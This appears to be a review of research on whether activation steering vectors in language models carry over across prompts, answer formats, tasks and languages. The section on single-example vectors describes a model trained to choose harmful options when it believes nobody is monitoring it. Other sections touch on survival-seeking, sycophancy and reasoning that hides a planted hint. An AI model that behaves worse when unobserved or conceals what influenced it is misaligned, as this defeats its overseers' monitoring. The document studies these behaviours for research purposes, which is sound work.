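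The vectors for survival, hallucination and coordination carried over well, with retained effects of about 0.9 or more under the opposing prompt. The vector for accepting changes to goals carried over poorly, with a retained effect of 0.23. The unsteered probability under the opposing prompt was 53%, which left room for a larger increase. Under the supportive prompt it was 79%, so a smaller gain would be expected there.

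The sycophancy vector had no positive matched effect that could carry over, and the refusal vector had only a small one. Each average comes from 50 questions, which the researchers had also used to compare layers, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

### What the geometry predicts

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis posted online in February 2026, Joschka Braun investigates why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. Braun used 36 question sets of the same kind with Llama 2 7B, and measured two properties of the activations used to compute each vector.

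The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The second is how well the activations for matching and opposite answers separate along the vector. Braun projected each activation onto the line through the two averages and calculated

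d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

Here + marks the matching answers and − the opposite ones. A high d′ means the two groups are far apart relative to their spread. Both properties predicted larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. About a third of all test questions moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across question sets.

When differences point in conflicting directions, they partly cancel in the average, which makes the steering vector shorter. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Braun concludes that steering vectors are unreliable when a single direction is too simple to represent the behaviour.

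In the simplified letter model, low agreement could also come from a weak behaviour signal next to a strong letter signal, even if the behaviour has a single direction. If b and ℓ are at right angles and the letters are balanced, each difference is √(1 + |ℓ|²/|b|²) times as long as the vector. A ratio of 2 would mean that the letter part is 1.7 times as long as the behaviour part, and a ratio of 4 would mean that it is 3.9 times as long.

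A second experiment by Braun suggests that the answer letter is not the main problem. It compared seven ways of building steering vectors, some of which omit the letter. In these, an instruction or a set of examples encourages the behaviour in one prompt and discourages it in the other, and the activations are taken just before the model answers. With an instruction and no letter, ten pairs of prompts produced almost the same vector as 500 pairs. But these vectors steered no better than the usual ones. They may be so similar largely because every pair for a given behaviour repeats the same instruction.

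Braun tried all the vectors on plain questions with no instructions or examples, so this was also a small test of new wording. Vectors from the seven prompt types had similar average effects, although their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The vectors often succeeded on different questions, so similar averages don't mean that they changed the model in the same way.

Braun also found that trained classifiers could separate the activations even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model represents those behaviours clearly, because Braun tested each classifier on the same 1,000 points used to train it. The activations have 4,096 dimensions, and 1,000 points in that many dimensions can nearly always be separated, whatever their labels.

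In November 2026, Hundia and colleagues found that d′ can help choose which layer to steer. In multiple-choice tests of five behaviours and three newer models, steering at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the improvement found by a full search. Choosing the best of the three layers with the highest d′ gave 97%. The position of an answer's activation along the line also showed almost perfectly whether the answer matched the behaviour, but only for the three behaviours with high d′. In free writing, this check was inconsistent.

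### Function vectors across templates

A function vector represents a task, such as giving a word's opposite, rather than a trait. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether such vectors still work when the wording changes. Nadaf built each vector by taking the average activations for 15 prompts with correct examples of the task and subtracting the average activations for 15 prompts without examples.

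The study covered 12 tasks with eight templates each, in natural, symbolic, question and formal styles. For opposites, one template was "The opposite of X is" and another was "antonym(X) =". Nadaf moved every vector to each of the other seven templates for its task, in six models with seven to nine billion parameters, which gave 4,032 combinations. These are some of the average accuracies for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

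| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Capital cities | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Plurals | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |

Steering vectors transferred about as well to a template in a different style as to one in the same style. The vector's quality mattered more. A vector that worked well on its own template usually worked well on others, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 across the models. As in Braun's comparison, the similarity between two vectors predicted transfer poorly. After Nadaf controlled for the task, cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in transfer.

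These vectors also do more than directly make the right answers more likely. When Nadaf translated them into the output words they would favour, the results were mostly irrelevant tokens, even for vectors with over 90% accuracy. This suggests that the later layers use these vectors to carry out the task, which they would not do with a vector that only encodes "A" or "B".

The transfer results are somewhat optimistic, however, because Nadaf reports accuracy at the best layer and strength found in the tests. They show that some version of a vector works on a new template, but not that one fixed edit does. Every template also contains a word that names its task, which gives the model a strong hint. Accuracy without steering varies by task, so the percentages above don't show how much of the steering effect was retained. Function vectors still seem to tolerate new wording well. Steering with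 a trait vector is harder when the prompt says nothing about the trait or asks for its opposite.

### From choosing a letter to writing an answer

Tan's group and Braun tested only multiple-choice answers. Panickssery and colleagues had also tested free-form answers, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. They reported that their vectors carried over to free-form answers in every case, whereas further training on multiple-choice sycophancy questions did not affect such answers. Hundia and colleagues describe the same experiments as showing limited transfer.

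*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, November 2026) reports a stricter test. Raj built vectors from multiple-choice questions for four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Raj chose each layer and steering strength using separate multiple-choice questions, allowing a loss of at most 3 percentage points on three general benchmarks, then kept these settings fixed for a free-writing test with 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the behaviour, with no indication of which answers had been steered.

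| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy kept the intended order. The negative refusal vector lowered refusal, but the positive one did not raise it above the unsteered level. Hallucination rose by about the same amount in both directions, which suggests that the edit mostly disturbed the model, since a model that writes less coherently makes more false statements. Hundia and colleagues also warn that a judge can mistake nonsense for hallucination. Raj compared the vectors with random ones only on multiple-choice questions, where the random ones had almost no effect. Repeating the comparison in free writing would show how much of the rise in hallucination comes from disturbance.

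Steering also sometimes kept Llama 3.1 from ending its free-form answers, a failure that can't occur when a model picks one letter. This happened on 7 of 24 prompts under negative refusal steering and on 5 of 24 under positive hallucination steering. Raj removed these prompts before scoring, so the averages leave out some of the answers that steering affected most.

High separation (d′) in multiple-choice tests doesn't seem to predict success in free writing. Hallucination had a high d′ in Hundia's tests and sycophancy a low one, yet sycophancy was the one that carried over in Raj's study. The two studies share only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

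### Building the vector from free text

If the multiple-choice format is the problem, an obvious remedy is to build the vector from written answers. Hundia and colleagues did this by giving a model the same prompt twice, once with a system prompt that asked for the behaviour and once with one that asked for its opposite. But a written answer has no single letter at which to compare activations, so they tried three positions:

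- **The whole response.** They averaged the activations over all its tokens, which captures the behaviour as the model expresses it.
- **The last token of the response.** By this point the model has processed the whole answer, so the activations might summarise it.
- **The last token of the prompt.** Here the model is about to answer, and the activations may reflect how it is going to respond.

For the first two positions, they removed the system prompt and ran the model on the finished answers. For the third, they kept it because the two prompts would otherwise be identical. They used 128 pairs to build each vector, 32 prompts to tune the layer and strength, and 32 more for the final test. They rejected any setting that made more than a few responses incoherent. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, averaged across the three models, at the layer that did best on the tuning prompts.

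| Behaviour | No steering | Whole response | Last response token | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Accepting changes to its goals | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Hallucination | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Wanting to survive | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Sycophancy | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Taking the steering vector from the last response token worked worst for every behaviour. That token is often punctuation or an end marker, so much of its activation may reflect the text ending. Averaging over the response worked well for every behaviour except survival, where the score in one model, Qwen3.5, rose only from 0.39 to 0.45. The last prompt token was the most consistent, but its vector may partly represent being instructed to show the behaviour.

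These effects are large, including for hallucination, where Raj's vectors had failed. But Hundia and colleagues derived their vectors from free writing and tested them only on more free writing, so the results don't show that such vectors also work on multiple-choice questions. They didn't test refusal, and they used only positive coefficients, so it's unclear whether the same vectors could reduce hallucination.

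They also allowed coefficients up to 10 and tuned them on free text, while Raj used coefficients no higher than 2, chosen from multiple-choice tests. The coefficients aren't directly comparable because the vectors differ in length. The source of the vector and the tuning of its strength changed together, so either could explain the better results.

### Three reasons for a failure

A steering vector that works on multiple-choice questions but fails in free writing may encode the answer format, be applied at the wrong strength, or target a behaviour that no single direction captures.

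The right steering strength can easily differ between formats. In a multiple-choice test, the vector has to change one choice, while in free writing it acts on hundreds of tokens in turn, and each disturbed token becomes part of the input for the next. The activation before steering can differ too. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that contrastive activation addition does not adjust for how much of the behaviour the model already shows. Suppose a model refuses when its activation along some direction exceeds 1. Adding 2 is about right for prompts that start at −0.5, but it takes prompts that start at 0.9 far beyond the threshold, perhaps into a range that did not occur in training. One of the Sokoban edits avoided this problem by raising a score to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount.

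Researchers could separate the three causes by building one vector from each format and testing both vectors in both formats at a range of strengths.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The multiple-choice vector works in free writing at a different strength | The strength suited only one format |
| The multiple-choice vector fails in free writing at every strength, but the free-text vector works in both formats | The multiple-choice vector encodes its format |
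| Each vector works only in its own format, or neither works reliably anywhere | The behaviour has no single direction that serves both formats |

Poor examples or a bad choice of layer could also explain the last result, in which both vectors fail. Success at a new steering strength wouldn't show that the original edit carried over.

Hallucination probably does have a direction, since a free-text vector raised the hallucination score of Llama 3.1 8B, which both studies used, from about 0.3 to over 0.9. Raj's failure with hallucination more likely comes from the vectors' format, their strength, or a direction that differs between the two formats. Llama 3.1's endless answers suggest that strength was at least part of the problem. The negative refusal vector worked, which suggests that the refusal direction has some influence in free writing. Testing positive refusal vectors at several strengths,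 on prompts that the unsteered model rarely refuses, would show whether they can raise refusal in free writing too.

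## Steering vectors moved to new tasks and datasets

Switching to a new task can change much more than switching to new wording or a new answer format. An e-mail differs from a quiz answer in purpose, length and reader, so a trait such as sarcasm has to be expressed differently. Two studies from July 2026 moved steering vectors between settings and came to different conclusions. One found that many writing styles became weaker or stronger when the model's task changed, while the other found that a vector's source hardly mattered.

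### Writing styles in summaries and e-mails

Melanie Subbiah, Zara Hall and Kathleen McKeown tested vectors for 36 writing styles in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, using Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They made the vectors with a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Chen's group called its vectors persona vectors, because they represented character traits such as malice and sycophancy. The method starts from a short description of the trait:

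1. **Write the prompts.** A strong language model, in this case Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes instructions to show the trait, instructions to avoid it, and questions on everyday subjects, such as what makes a good cup of coffee.
2. **Collect answers.** The model that the researchers want to steer answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. A second model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researchers keep answers that score above 50 when the instruction was to show the trait, and below 50 when it was to avoid it.
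3. **Subtract the averages.** The vector is the average activation over all tokens of the answers with the trait, minus the same average for the answers without it.

Varying the questions helps keep their subject matter out of the vector. But every example is an answer to a short question, so the vector may partly represent what the style looks like in such answers.

The researchers chose a layer and strength for each vector using five of the source questions at a time. They picked the setting with the strongest style among those whose answers averaged at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. They then applied the vectors to PLUME, a benchmark for personalised writing. The model had to write 125 summaries of texts such as news stories, forum posts and film reviews, and 100 e-mails based on other documents.

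Some styles were hard to steer even on the source questions. Steering toward bullet points, rhetorical questions and a formal tone was among the most successful in both models, while steering toward rhyme, screenplay format and the style of a tweet was among the least. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that vectors work best for styles that are common in the models' output and affect the whole text. Rhyme, for example, matters mostly at the end of a line, but the vector acts on every token.

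In the new tasks, second-person narration and headers became much weaker in both models, while tweet style became much stronger. More styles weakened in summaries than in e-mails. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that steering depends heavily on context and that the vectors may capture parts of the source task as well as the trait.

### Two judges and no baseline

GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers to the source questions on a scale from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o judged the summaries and e-mails on a scale from −2 to 2, using different instructions. Subbiah and colleagues calculate a style's loss by subtracting its score on the summaries and e-mails from its score on the source questions, but they don't explain in the text how they made the two scales comparable.

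Even a sensible conversion could create apparent gains and losses. Suppose we stretch the second scale so that −2 becomes 0 and 2 becomes 100. If a text shows no trace of a style, the first judge might give it 0 and the second might give it −1, which becomes 25, so the style seems to have gained 25 points although the text is the same. If the first judge gives a strongly styled text 95 and the second gives it 1, which becomes 75, the style seems to have lost 20. Weak styles would therefore appear to gain and strong ones to lose, and tweet style, which gained so much, had been one of the weakest.

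Comparing the styles' rankings in the two settings would be fairer, because a difference in scales alone wouldn't change their order. Scoring all the texts with both judges would be better still. The researchers kept the judge and the questions fixed when they tested two vectors at once, so a change of judge can't explain the loss they found. Adding a second vector, which is also a change of conditions, lowered the average expression of the two styles by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combining the vectors.

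The transfer scores also don't account for what the model does without steering. Chatbots often address the reader as "you" and put headers in their answers to general questions, so part of the original scores for these two styles may not come from the edit. PLUME uses both headers and tweet style for summaries of forum posts. A short summary has little room for headers but already looks somewhat like a tweet. The opposite results for headers and tweet style could therefore reflect the length of a summary more than any change in the vectors' effects. Subtracting the unsteered scores in both settings, as the retained effect does, would correct for this.

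The researchers chose the setting for each vector that scored best on the source questions, which could also exaggerate the losses. They describe that score as a best case.

The researchers' interpretation, that the vectors capture parts of their source task, is plausible, but the results could have another cause. They themselves say that summaries are usually impersonal, so it may be unnatural for a model to add much style to them. If so, a vector made from summaries would also work poorly. The researchers made no such vectors, so they can't tell whether their vectors transferred poorly or style is hard to steer in summaries.

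Subbiah and colleagues also warn that vectors may be unreliable for monitoring, which means detecting a trait in text, but their experiments tested only steering. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) gives more direct evidence from two small Llama models. Its sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and detectors worked very well within a group but poorly between groups. Its deception datasets did not divide this way.

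### Making a model mention a hint

Nguyen and colleagues made the comparison that the writing study lacks, using vectors meant to make a model mention a hint planted in a multiple-choice question. Their main vectors are the average activations from reasoning that mentions the hint minus the average from reasoning that doesn't. They used questions from MMLU (many school and university subjects), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

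They distinguish two kinds of generalization. Efficacy generalization is whether steering works in a given model and setting, using a vector made for that setting. Transfer generalization is whether a vector made in one setting helps in another. A method can have poor efficacy generalization but good transfer generalization. For example, if no vector has much effect on GPQA, a vector made from MMLU may still do as well there as one made from GPQA.

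That is roughly what happened. Steering reliably increased mentions of hints only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models, and even there the effect varied by question set. The table gives results for the hint that a Stanford professor favours an answer. Hidden use is the share of answers choosing the hinted option whose reasoning doesn't mention the hint.

| Question set | Started mentioning the hint | Stopped mentioning it | Net change | Hidden use before | Hidden use after |
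|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +26 points | 31% | 5% |
| BBH | 13% | 3% | +10 points | 33% | 23% |
| GPQA | 22% | 16% | +6 points | 39% | 37% |

The gain on GPQA could be chance, since its 90% interval runs from −3 to +15 points. Steering changed many GPQA answers, but often in the wrong direction. Question difficulty doesn't explain the pattern, because Gemma is about equally accurate on MMLU and BBH without a hint.

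A measure that leaves out losses can hide the problem on GPQA. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the earlier study *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* counted successes only among reasoning that was unfaithful before steering, and reported losses separately. By a similar count, steering Gemma would have succeeded in about 76% of the MMLU cases where the reasoning had left out the hint (29 of every 38) and 49% of those on GPQA (22 of every 45), even though the net gain on GPQA was only 6 points.

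### One row and one column of the grid

In Nguyen's grid of question sets, the size of the BBH vector's effect depended on which set the researchers tested it on. On BBH itself, the vector increased mentions by 10 points. On MMLU, its effect was comparable to the 26-point effect of MMLU's own vector, and on GPQA it was comparable to the 6-point effect of GPQA's own vector.

In the MMLU column, the test questions stay the same and the vector changes. Vectors from BBH and GPQA did about as well as the one from MMLU. If the values within each column matched exactly, the GPQA and MMLU vectors would both perform exactly as well as a local replacement. Yet the GPQA vector's retained effect on MMLU would be 26/6, or 4.3, while the MMLU vector's retained effect on GPQA would be 6/26, or 0.23.

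Nguyen and colleagues caution that they chose a separate layer for each vector, so a difference between question sets could come from the choice of layer. But the MMLU column includes vectors from layers 3, 10 and 15 with similar effects, which makes it less likely that layer choice explains why steering works so well on MMLU.

The vectors in that column also point in different directions. The BBH vector had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the MMLU vector, yet both increased mentions on MMLU. The transfer therefore can't be due to every question set producing the same vector.

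A second grid used only GPQA questions and varied the hint. The hints were the professor's opinion, a block of data about the question, a piece of grading code, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and giving it the supposed answer. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors increased mentions of their own hints by 6, 4, 1 and 18 points respectively. As in the first grid, vectors from different hints had similar effects when tested on the same hint. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the question sets. Across all three models, the effect of a moved vector had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect of the test hint's own vector, but the correlation fell to 0.41 when the researchers measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions.

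### Mentioning the hint or following it

A vector that makes the hint more prominent could increase mentions of the hint by making the model follow it more often. This would defeat the purpose, because the researchers wanted the model to disclose what had influenced it, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer.

To check, they counted how often the model chose the hinted option. For Gemma-3 12B, this rate went from 71% to 70% across the four hints on GPQA. With the professor hint on MMLU, it went from 32% to 35%. These changes are much too small to account for the extra mentions.

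The check assumes that choosing the hinted option means using the hint. This is usually reasonable, since 76% to 87% of wrong answers were the hinted option, compared with about a third if the model had picked randomly among the wrong options on a four-option question. But the count misses cases where the hint influenced the reasoning without determining the answer. The total could also stay stable while some answers moved toward the hint and others moved away from it.

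Most of the new mentions on MMLU seem to have come from answers that did not follow the hint. Before steering, Gemma chose the hinted option in 32% of cases and hid the hint in 31% of those, or about 10% of all answers. After steering, it chose the hinted option in 35% of cases and hid the hint in 5% of those, or about 2% of all answers. This drop accounts for only about 8 of the 26 points. In the rest, the model mentioned the hint but chose another option, which it could do honestly by mentioning the professor's view and rejecting it. The vector seems to make the model more likely to discuss the hint in general, which includes admitting the hint's influence when there is some.

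How the researchers built the vector also made little difference. They tried three methods besides the main one. One used ready-made reasoning that mentioned or ignored the hint, and the other two adjusted a vector until the model became likely to produce a chosen text. In one of those two, the text said only that the model would consider the hints in the problem, without naming a particular hint. All four methods increased mentions of the hint on MMLU by 24 to 28 points. The transfer grids use only the main method, so they don't show whether the other vectors would carry over equally well.

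### Reconciling the two studies

The studies measured different things, and their results may not conflict as much as their conclusions do.

| | Writing styles | Mentioning a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Change of setting | From short questions to summaries and e-mails | From one multiple-choice set or hint to another |
| What steering has to produce | A style, often throughout the text | At least one mention of the hint |
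| Models | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-3 4B and 12B, Qwen-3.5 9B |
| Judge | Different in the two settings | The same in every setting |
| Score | Expression after steering | Change from the unsteered model |
| Vectors made in the test setting | None | One for every setting |

How well a steering vector transfers probably depends on the kind of trait. A model can mention a hint in one sentence anywhere in its reasoning, but a rhyming summary requires coordinated choices throughout.

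The new task also has to give the model an occasion to show the trait. Every question in Nguyen's tests contained a hint that the model could mention, but a factual summary offers little reason for an emotional outburst or a rhetorical question. A robot's speed is an even easier trait to transfer because every movement has a speed. *DiMaS* (2026) reports that steering a robot arm to move more slowly still worked on separate sets of tasks.

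The studies are harder to compare because they have no model in common and because two of Nguyen's three models barely responded to steering in most settings. Gemma-3 12B had better results, but three models are too few to show that its size was the reason.

The different measurements alone could explain a lot. We can't calculate a retained effect for any of the writing styles because different judges gave the scores and there was no baseline. The most useful next experiment would be to make style vectors from summaries, test them and the original vectors on new summaries, and score everything with one judge. If both kinds of vector did badly, the task would be the problem. If only the original vectors did badly, Subbiah's interpretation would have much better support.

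### How the steering strength changes the answer

Subbiah and colleagues used short questions to tune a single strength for each vector. That strength may be too weak or too strong for a summary. If a vector fails on summaries when tested only at that strength, the cause could be either the strength or a vector that doesn't fit the task.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, examined this problem by moving vectors from single-turn chat to an agent that uses tools over several turns. Pinto divided the effect in the agent setting by the effect in chat, which is how the retained effect is calculated. In all five scorable cases, the ratio was above 1 at one strength and below 1 at another. For one vector in Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11.

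An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the effect E of a vector follows an S-shaped curve

E(α) = α⁴ / (α⁴ + m⁴)

where m is the strength that gives half the maximum effect. Let m be 4 in chat and 6 in the agent setting. The vector can reach the same maximum in both, but the agent needs more of it.

| Strength α | Effect in chat | Effect in the agent | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|
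| 3 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The vector would seem to have lost three quarters of its effect if a researcher tested only α = 3, but to have carried over almost perfectly at α = 12.

Pinto therefore recommends testing a range of strengths in both settings and comparing the midpoints, m, where the edit reaches half its maximum effect. In Gemma-3 12B, the agent's midpoint was 62% of chat's. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 21% higher than chat's, although this increase was no longer statistically clear under a stricter rule for excluding very strong edits. Pinto had wrongly predicted that Gemma's agent would also need a higher strength than chat. For now, researchers seem to have to measure the right strength in each new setting.

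A poorly chosen steering strength is a less likely explanation for Nguyen's results. On MMLU, the gain was 28, 26 and 28 points at coefficients of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, and the effects on BBH and GPQA also changed little. The researchers tested only a threefold range, so a much stronger or weaker edit could still behave differently.

### Persona vectors outside their source questions

Persona vectors for character traits may transfer better to new tasks than those for writing styles, because a malicious or sycophantic character could affect almost any task. The available tests only partly support this.

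Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humour from early versions of OLMo-3-7B that had been trained only to predict text. These versions can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do in a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet. They then added the vectors to the finished chat model and tested it on 20 neutral prompts that they hadn't used to extract the vectors.

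Vectors from the early versions still increased the traits in the chat model, so a direction found in stories about Alex could change what an assistant says in its own voice. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so, as on MMLU, vectors with rather different directions could have similar effects. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared other ways of drawing out a trait, including dialogue and narration. All produced working vectors, but each emphasized somewhat different aspects of the character.

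These tests change the model and the source format, but the chat model still only answers prompts. They don't show, for example, whether a sycophancy vector would make a model praise bad code or give a weak essay a high mark.

Vectors for general roles can also help with a specific problem. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, vectors for critical characters such as a skeptic or a judge reduced sycophancy, even though the researchers used no examples of sycophancy to find them. Compared with a vector made specifically to reduce sycophancy, vectors for selected roles achieved 68% of the reduction in a Gemma model and 98% in a Qwen model. The researchers still had to tune the strength for sycophancy, so only the direction carried over.

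A steering vector can shift a trait in the same direction on new data while the size of its effect changes. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) describes applying a vector for one component of empathy to 200 situations from another dataset, without recalculating it. Positive steering raised that component and negative steering lowered it in every model. The increases varied substantially between models, while the decreases were more uniform. The new situations all involved distressing emotions, to match the source data, so the test used data fairly similar to the original.

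*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) uses a set of directions for each persona instead of a single vector. It measures the loss when these move to a new task as

cost = (|R_in| − |R_out|) / |R_in|

where R_in and R_out are the ranges over which steering can change the persona in the source and new tasks. A cost of 0.3 means that the new task keeps 70% of the range. The method had one of the lowest costs when the researchers moved a "Chinese" persona to the maths problems of GSM-8K, but a much higher cost than the alternatives when they moved an emoji persona to general instructions. It kept the content of the answers largely intact in both cases. A simpler method had a more even cost but did more damage to the content, so a comparison of persona scores alone would miss part of the trade-off.

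A steering vector's effect can depend more on the character the model is playing than on the task. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that when the prompt told the model to play an evil character, adding one vector raised the average evil score of its answers to questions about itself from 3.14 to 4.9. Under the ordinary assistant character, the same vector left the score at 1.02, near the bottom of the scale, at every strength. The vector seems to strengthen whichever character is active. A researcher who tested it only with the evil character could easily and wrongly conclude that it makes any model evil.

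### Vectors trained on one example or a narrow task

Researchers can find a steering vector by gradient descent instead of averaging over hundreds of answers. They start with an arbitrary vector and repeatedly make small changes that improve a score, such as the probability of a chosen response to a single prompt. A vector trained on only one example could easily fit that example and nothing else.

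*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a blog post about a 2025 paper by Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan, describes a test on a model trained to behave badly when unobserved. In fictional scenarios, the model chose the harmful option if the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it, and the harmless one otherwise. The researchers trained each steering vector on one prompt where the model behaved well.

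Adding the best vector changed the model's choice in 93.4% of test scenarios where the model had behaved well, and subtracting it changed the choice in 83.4% of those where the model had behaved badly. The second result is more impressive because the vector was made without any prompts that led to bad behaviour. Other researchers had earlier used contrastive activation addition on prompts where the model behaved well, but both adding and subtracting their vector made the model choose harmful options.

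However, results varied a lot with the training example, and the figures above are for the vector that did best on the test scenarios, out of several. All the scenarios asked for a choice between two options. The vector carried over from one prompt to many others of the same kind, including some that led to the opposite behaviour, but this doesn't show that it would work when the model is writing code or using tools. Nguyen's optimized vectors don't show this either, because the researchers used about 283 target texts for a typical GPQA vector and left these vectors out of the transfer grids.

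Vectors trained on many examples of a narrow task provide better evidence of wide transfer. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied cases where fine-tuning on such a task also changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. In many of these cases, the fine-tuning had essentially added one constant vector that pushed the model toward a general concept. Training a steering vector directly had the same effects, changing behaviour in other domains related to the concept. This is much closer to portability than success on new questions of the same kind.

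Researchers trained Gemma 3 12B to choose either risky or safe options, and the model could then report its own tolerance for risk. According to *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, adding a single vector is enough to reproduce the trained behaviour. Steering also worked at roughly the same layers for choosing options and for answering questions about the model's own attitude. These are different tasks, so the vector could encode a disposition that carries over from one to the other. But the vector learned through fine-tuning was also strongly aligned with output words for safety or risk, so it might only make those words more likely, which could affect both kinds of answer. The vector that the researchers trained directly was harder to interpret in terms of output words, so a disposition remains a possible explanation. It would help to test the model on a task that reveals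 its attitude to risk without using any of those words, such as deciding how many tests to run before releasing a program.

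## Steering vectors moved across languages

Translating a prompt can keep its task and meaning the same while replacing nearly every token. A steering vector made from Chinese text should therefore work on English text only if the model represents the two languages in partly the same way.

### What languages share inside a model

In *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) ran about 100,000 factual sentences through two models in English and in machine-translated Chinese, and recorded which MLP neurons were active most often. Many of the same neurons were among the most active in both languages, especially in the middle layers and the last one. The researchers picked neurons by how often they were active, not by whether they distinguished one fact from another, so some of the shared neurons may be active for almost any text.

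The overlap varies by language. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) describes growing evidence that models can represent a text's meaning separately from its language, particularly for languages that were common in training. In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 2's activations for French, German, Italian and Spanish were close to those for English, while activations for languages such as Thai, Bengali and Telugu were generally further away.

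Mahmoud and colleagues also trained vectors that shift a language's activations toward those for English, which improved the models' answers in that language. When they moved these vectors between languages, transfer was weaker where the languages' representations were less similar. But they tried only six pairs, such as Spanish to German and Japanese to Chinese, all chosen for their similarity. They also report that adding a vector to English prompts did more harm the further its language was from English. In Llama 2, however, accuracy on English maths problems fell from 32.0% to 26.4% with the French vector and only to 30.8% with the Bengali one.

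*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) gives clearer figures for 12 languages. Average accuracy was 65.9% with a language's own vector, 63.6% with the nearest language's, 62.4% with random vectors and 62.1% with the farthest language's. The nearest language's vector kept about a third of the own-language vector's gain over random vectors, and the farthest language's kept none.

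These vectors represent languages, and researchers use them to improve a model's skill. Moving a vector for a behaviour is a different test.

### Figures of speech in six languages

Figures of speech are a hard case because an idiom translated word for word often makes no sense. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (May 2026), Liu, Zhan and colleagues made vectors for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German, except for sarcasm in Spanish and German, where they lacked data. Each vector was the average activation for up to 500 examples of the figure of speech, minus the average for an equal number of plain image captions in the same language.

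In the test, the researchers gave a model a new caption and an instruction to continue the sentence, both in the target language. The prompt didn't ask for figurative language. A second language model judged whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech. The researchers used separate data to make the vectors, to choose one layer for each of four models, and to run the final test on 500 captions per language. They scaled each vector to the typical size of the model's activations for target-language prompts, so its direction came entirely from the source language, but its strength also depended on the target language.

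The study made 408 comparisons, each with a different combination of model, source language, target language and figure of speech. On average, a vector from another language raised the rate of the intended figure from 12.1% to 20.4%. The change was a statistically significant increase in 233 comparisons and a significant decrease in 6. The average rate rose by 17.2 percentage points for metaphor, 5.6 for idiom, 5.1 for irony and 1.0 for sarcasm.

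Averaged over figures and source languages, the rate rose in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and target language. The exception was Bengali in Qwen3-8B. The rate for Bengali rose by only 0.2 and 1.7 points in two other models, and by 5.0 in Ministral. The table gives the rates for Qwen3-8B.

| Target language | No steering | Its own vectors | Other languages' vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2% | 21.9% | 26.0% |
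| Chinese | 14.7% | 28.0% | 24.1% |
| Bengali | 1.1% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Spanish | 5.4% | 12.9% | 19.4% |
| Italian | 7.6% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| German | 7.8% | 20.2% | 27.2% |

In English, Spanish and German, vectors from other languages worked better than the language's own. Liu and colleagues also averaged the other languages' vectors into one, which matched or beat the language's own vector in 15 of the 24 combinations. When they removed the part of a language's own vector that lay along this average, the vector worked less well in all 24. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from a direction that the languages share. *SteerEval* (2026) similarly reports that, in models that score summaries, a vector averaged over languages helped in Russian and Turkish, where those languages' own vectors had hurt performance. This may be because averaging cancels noise specific to each language.

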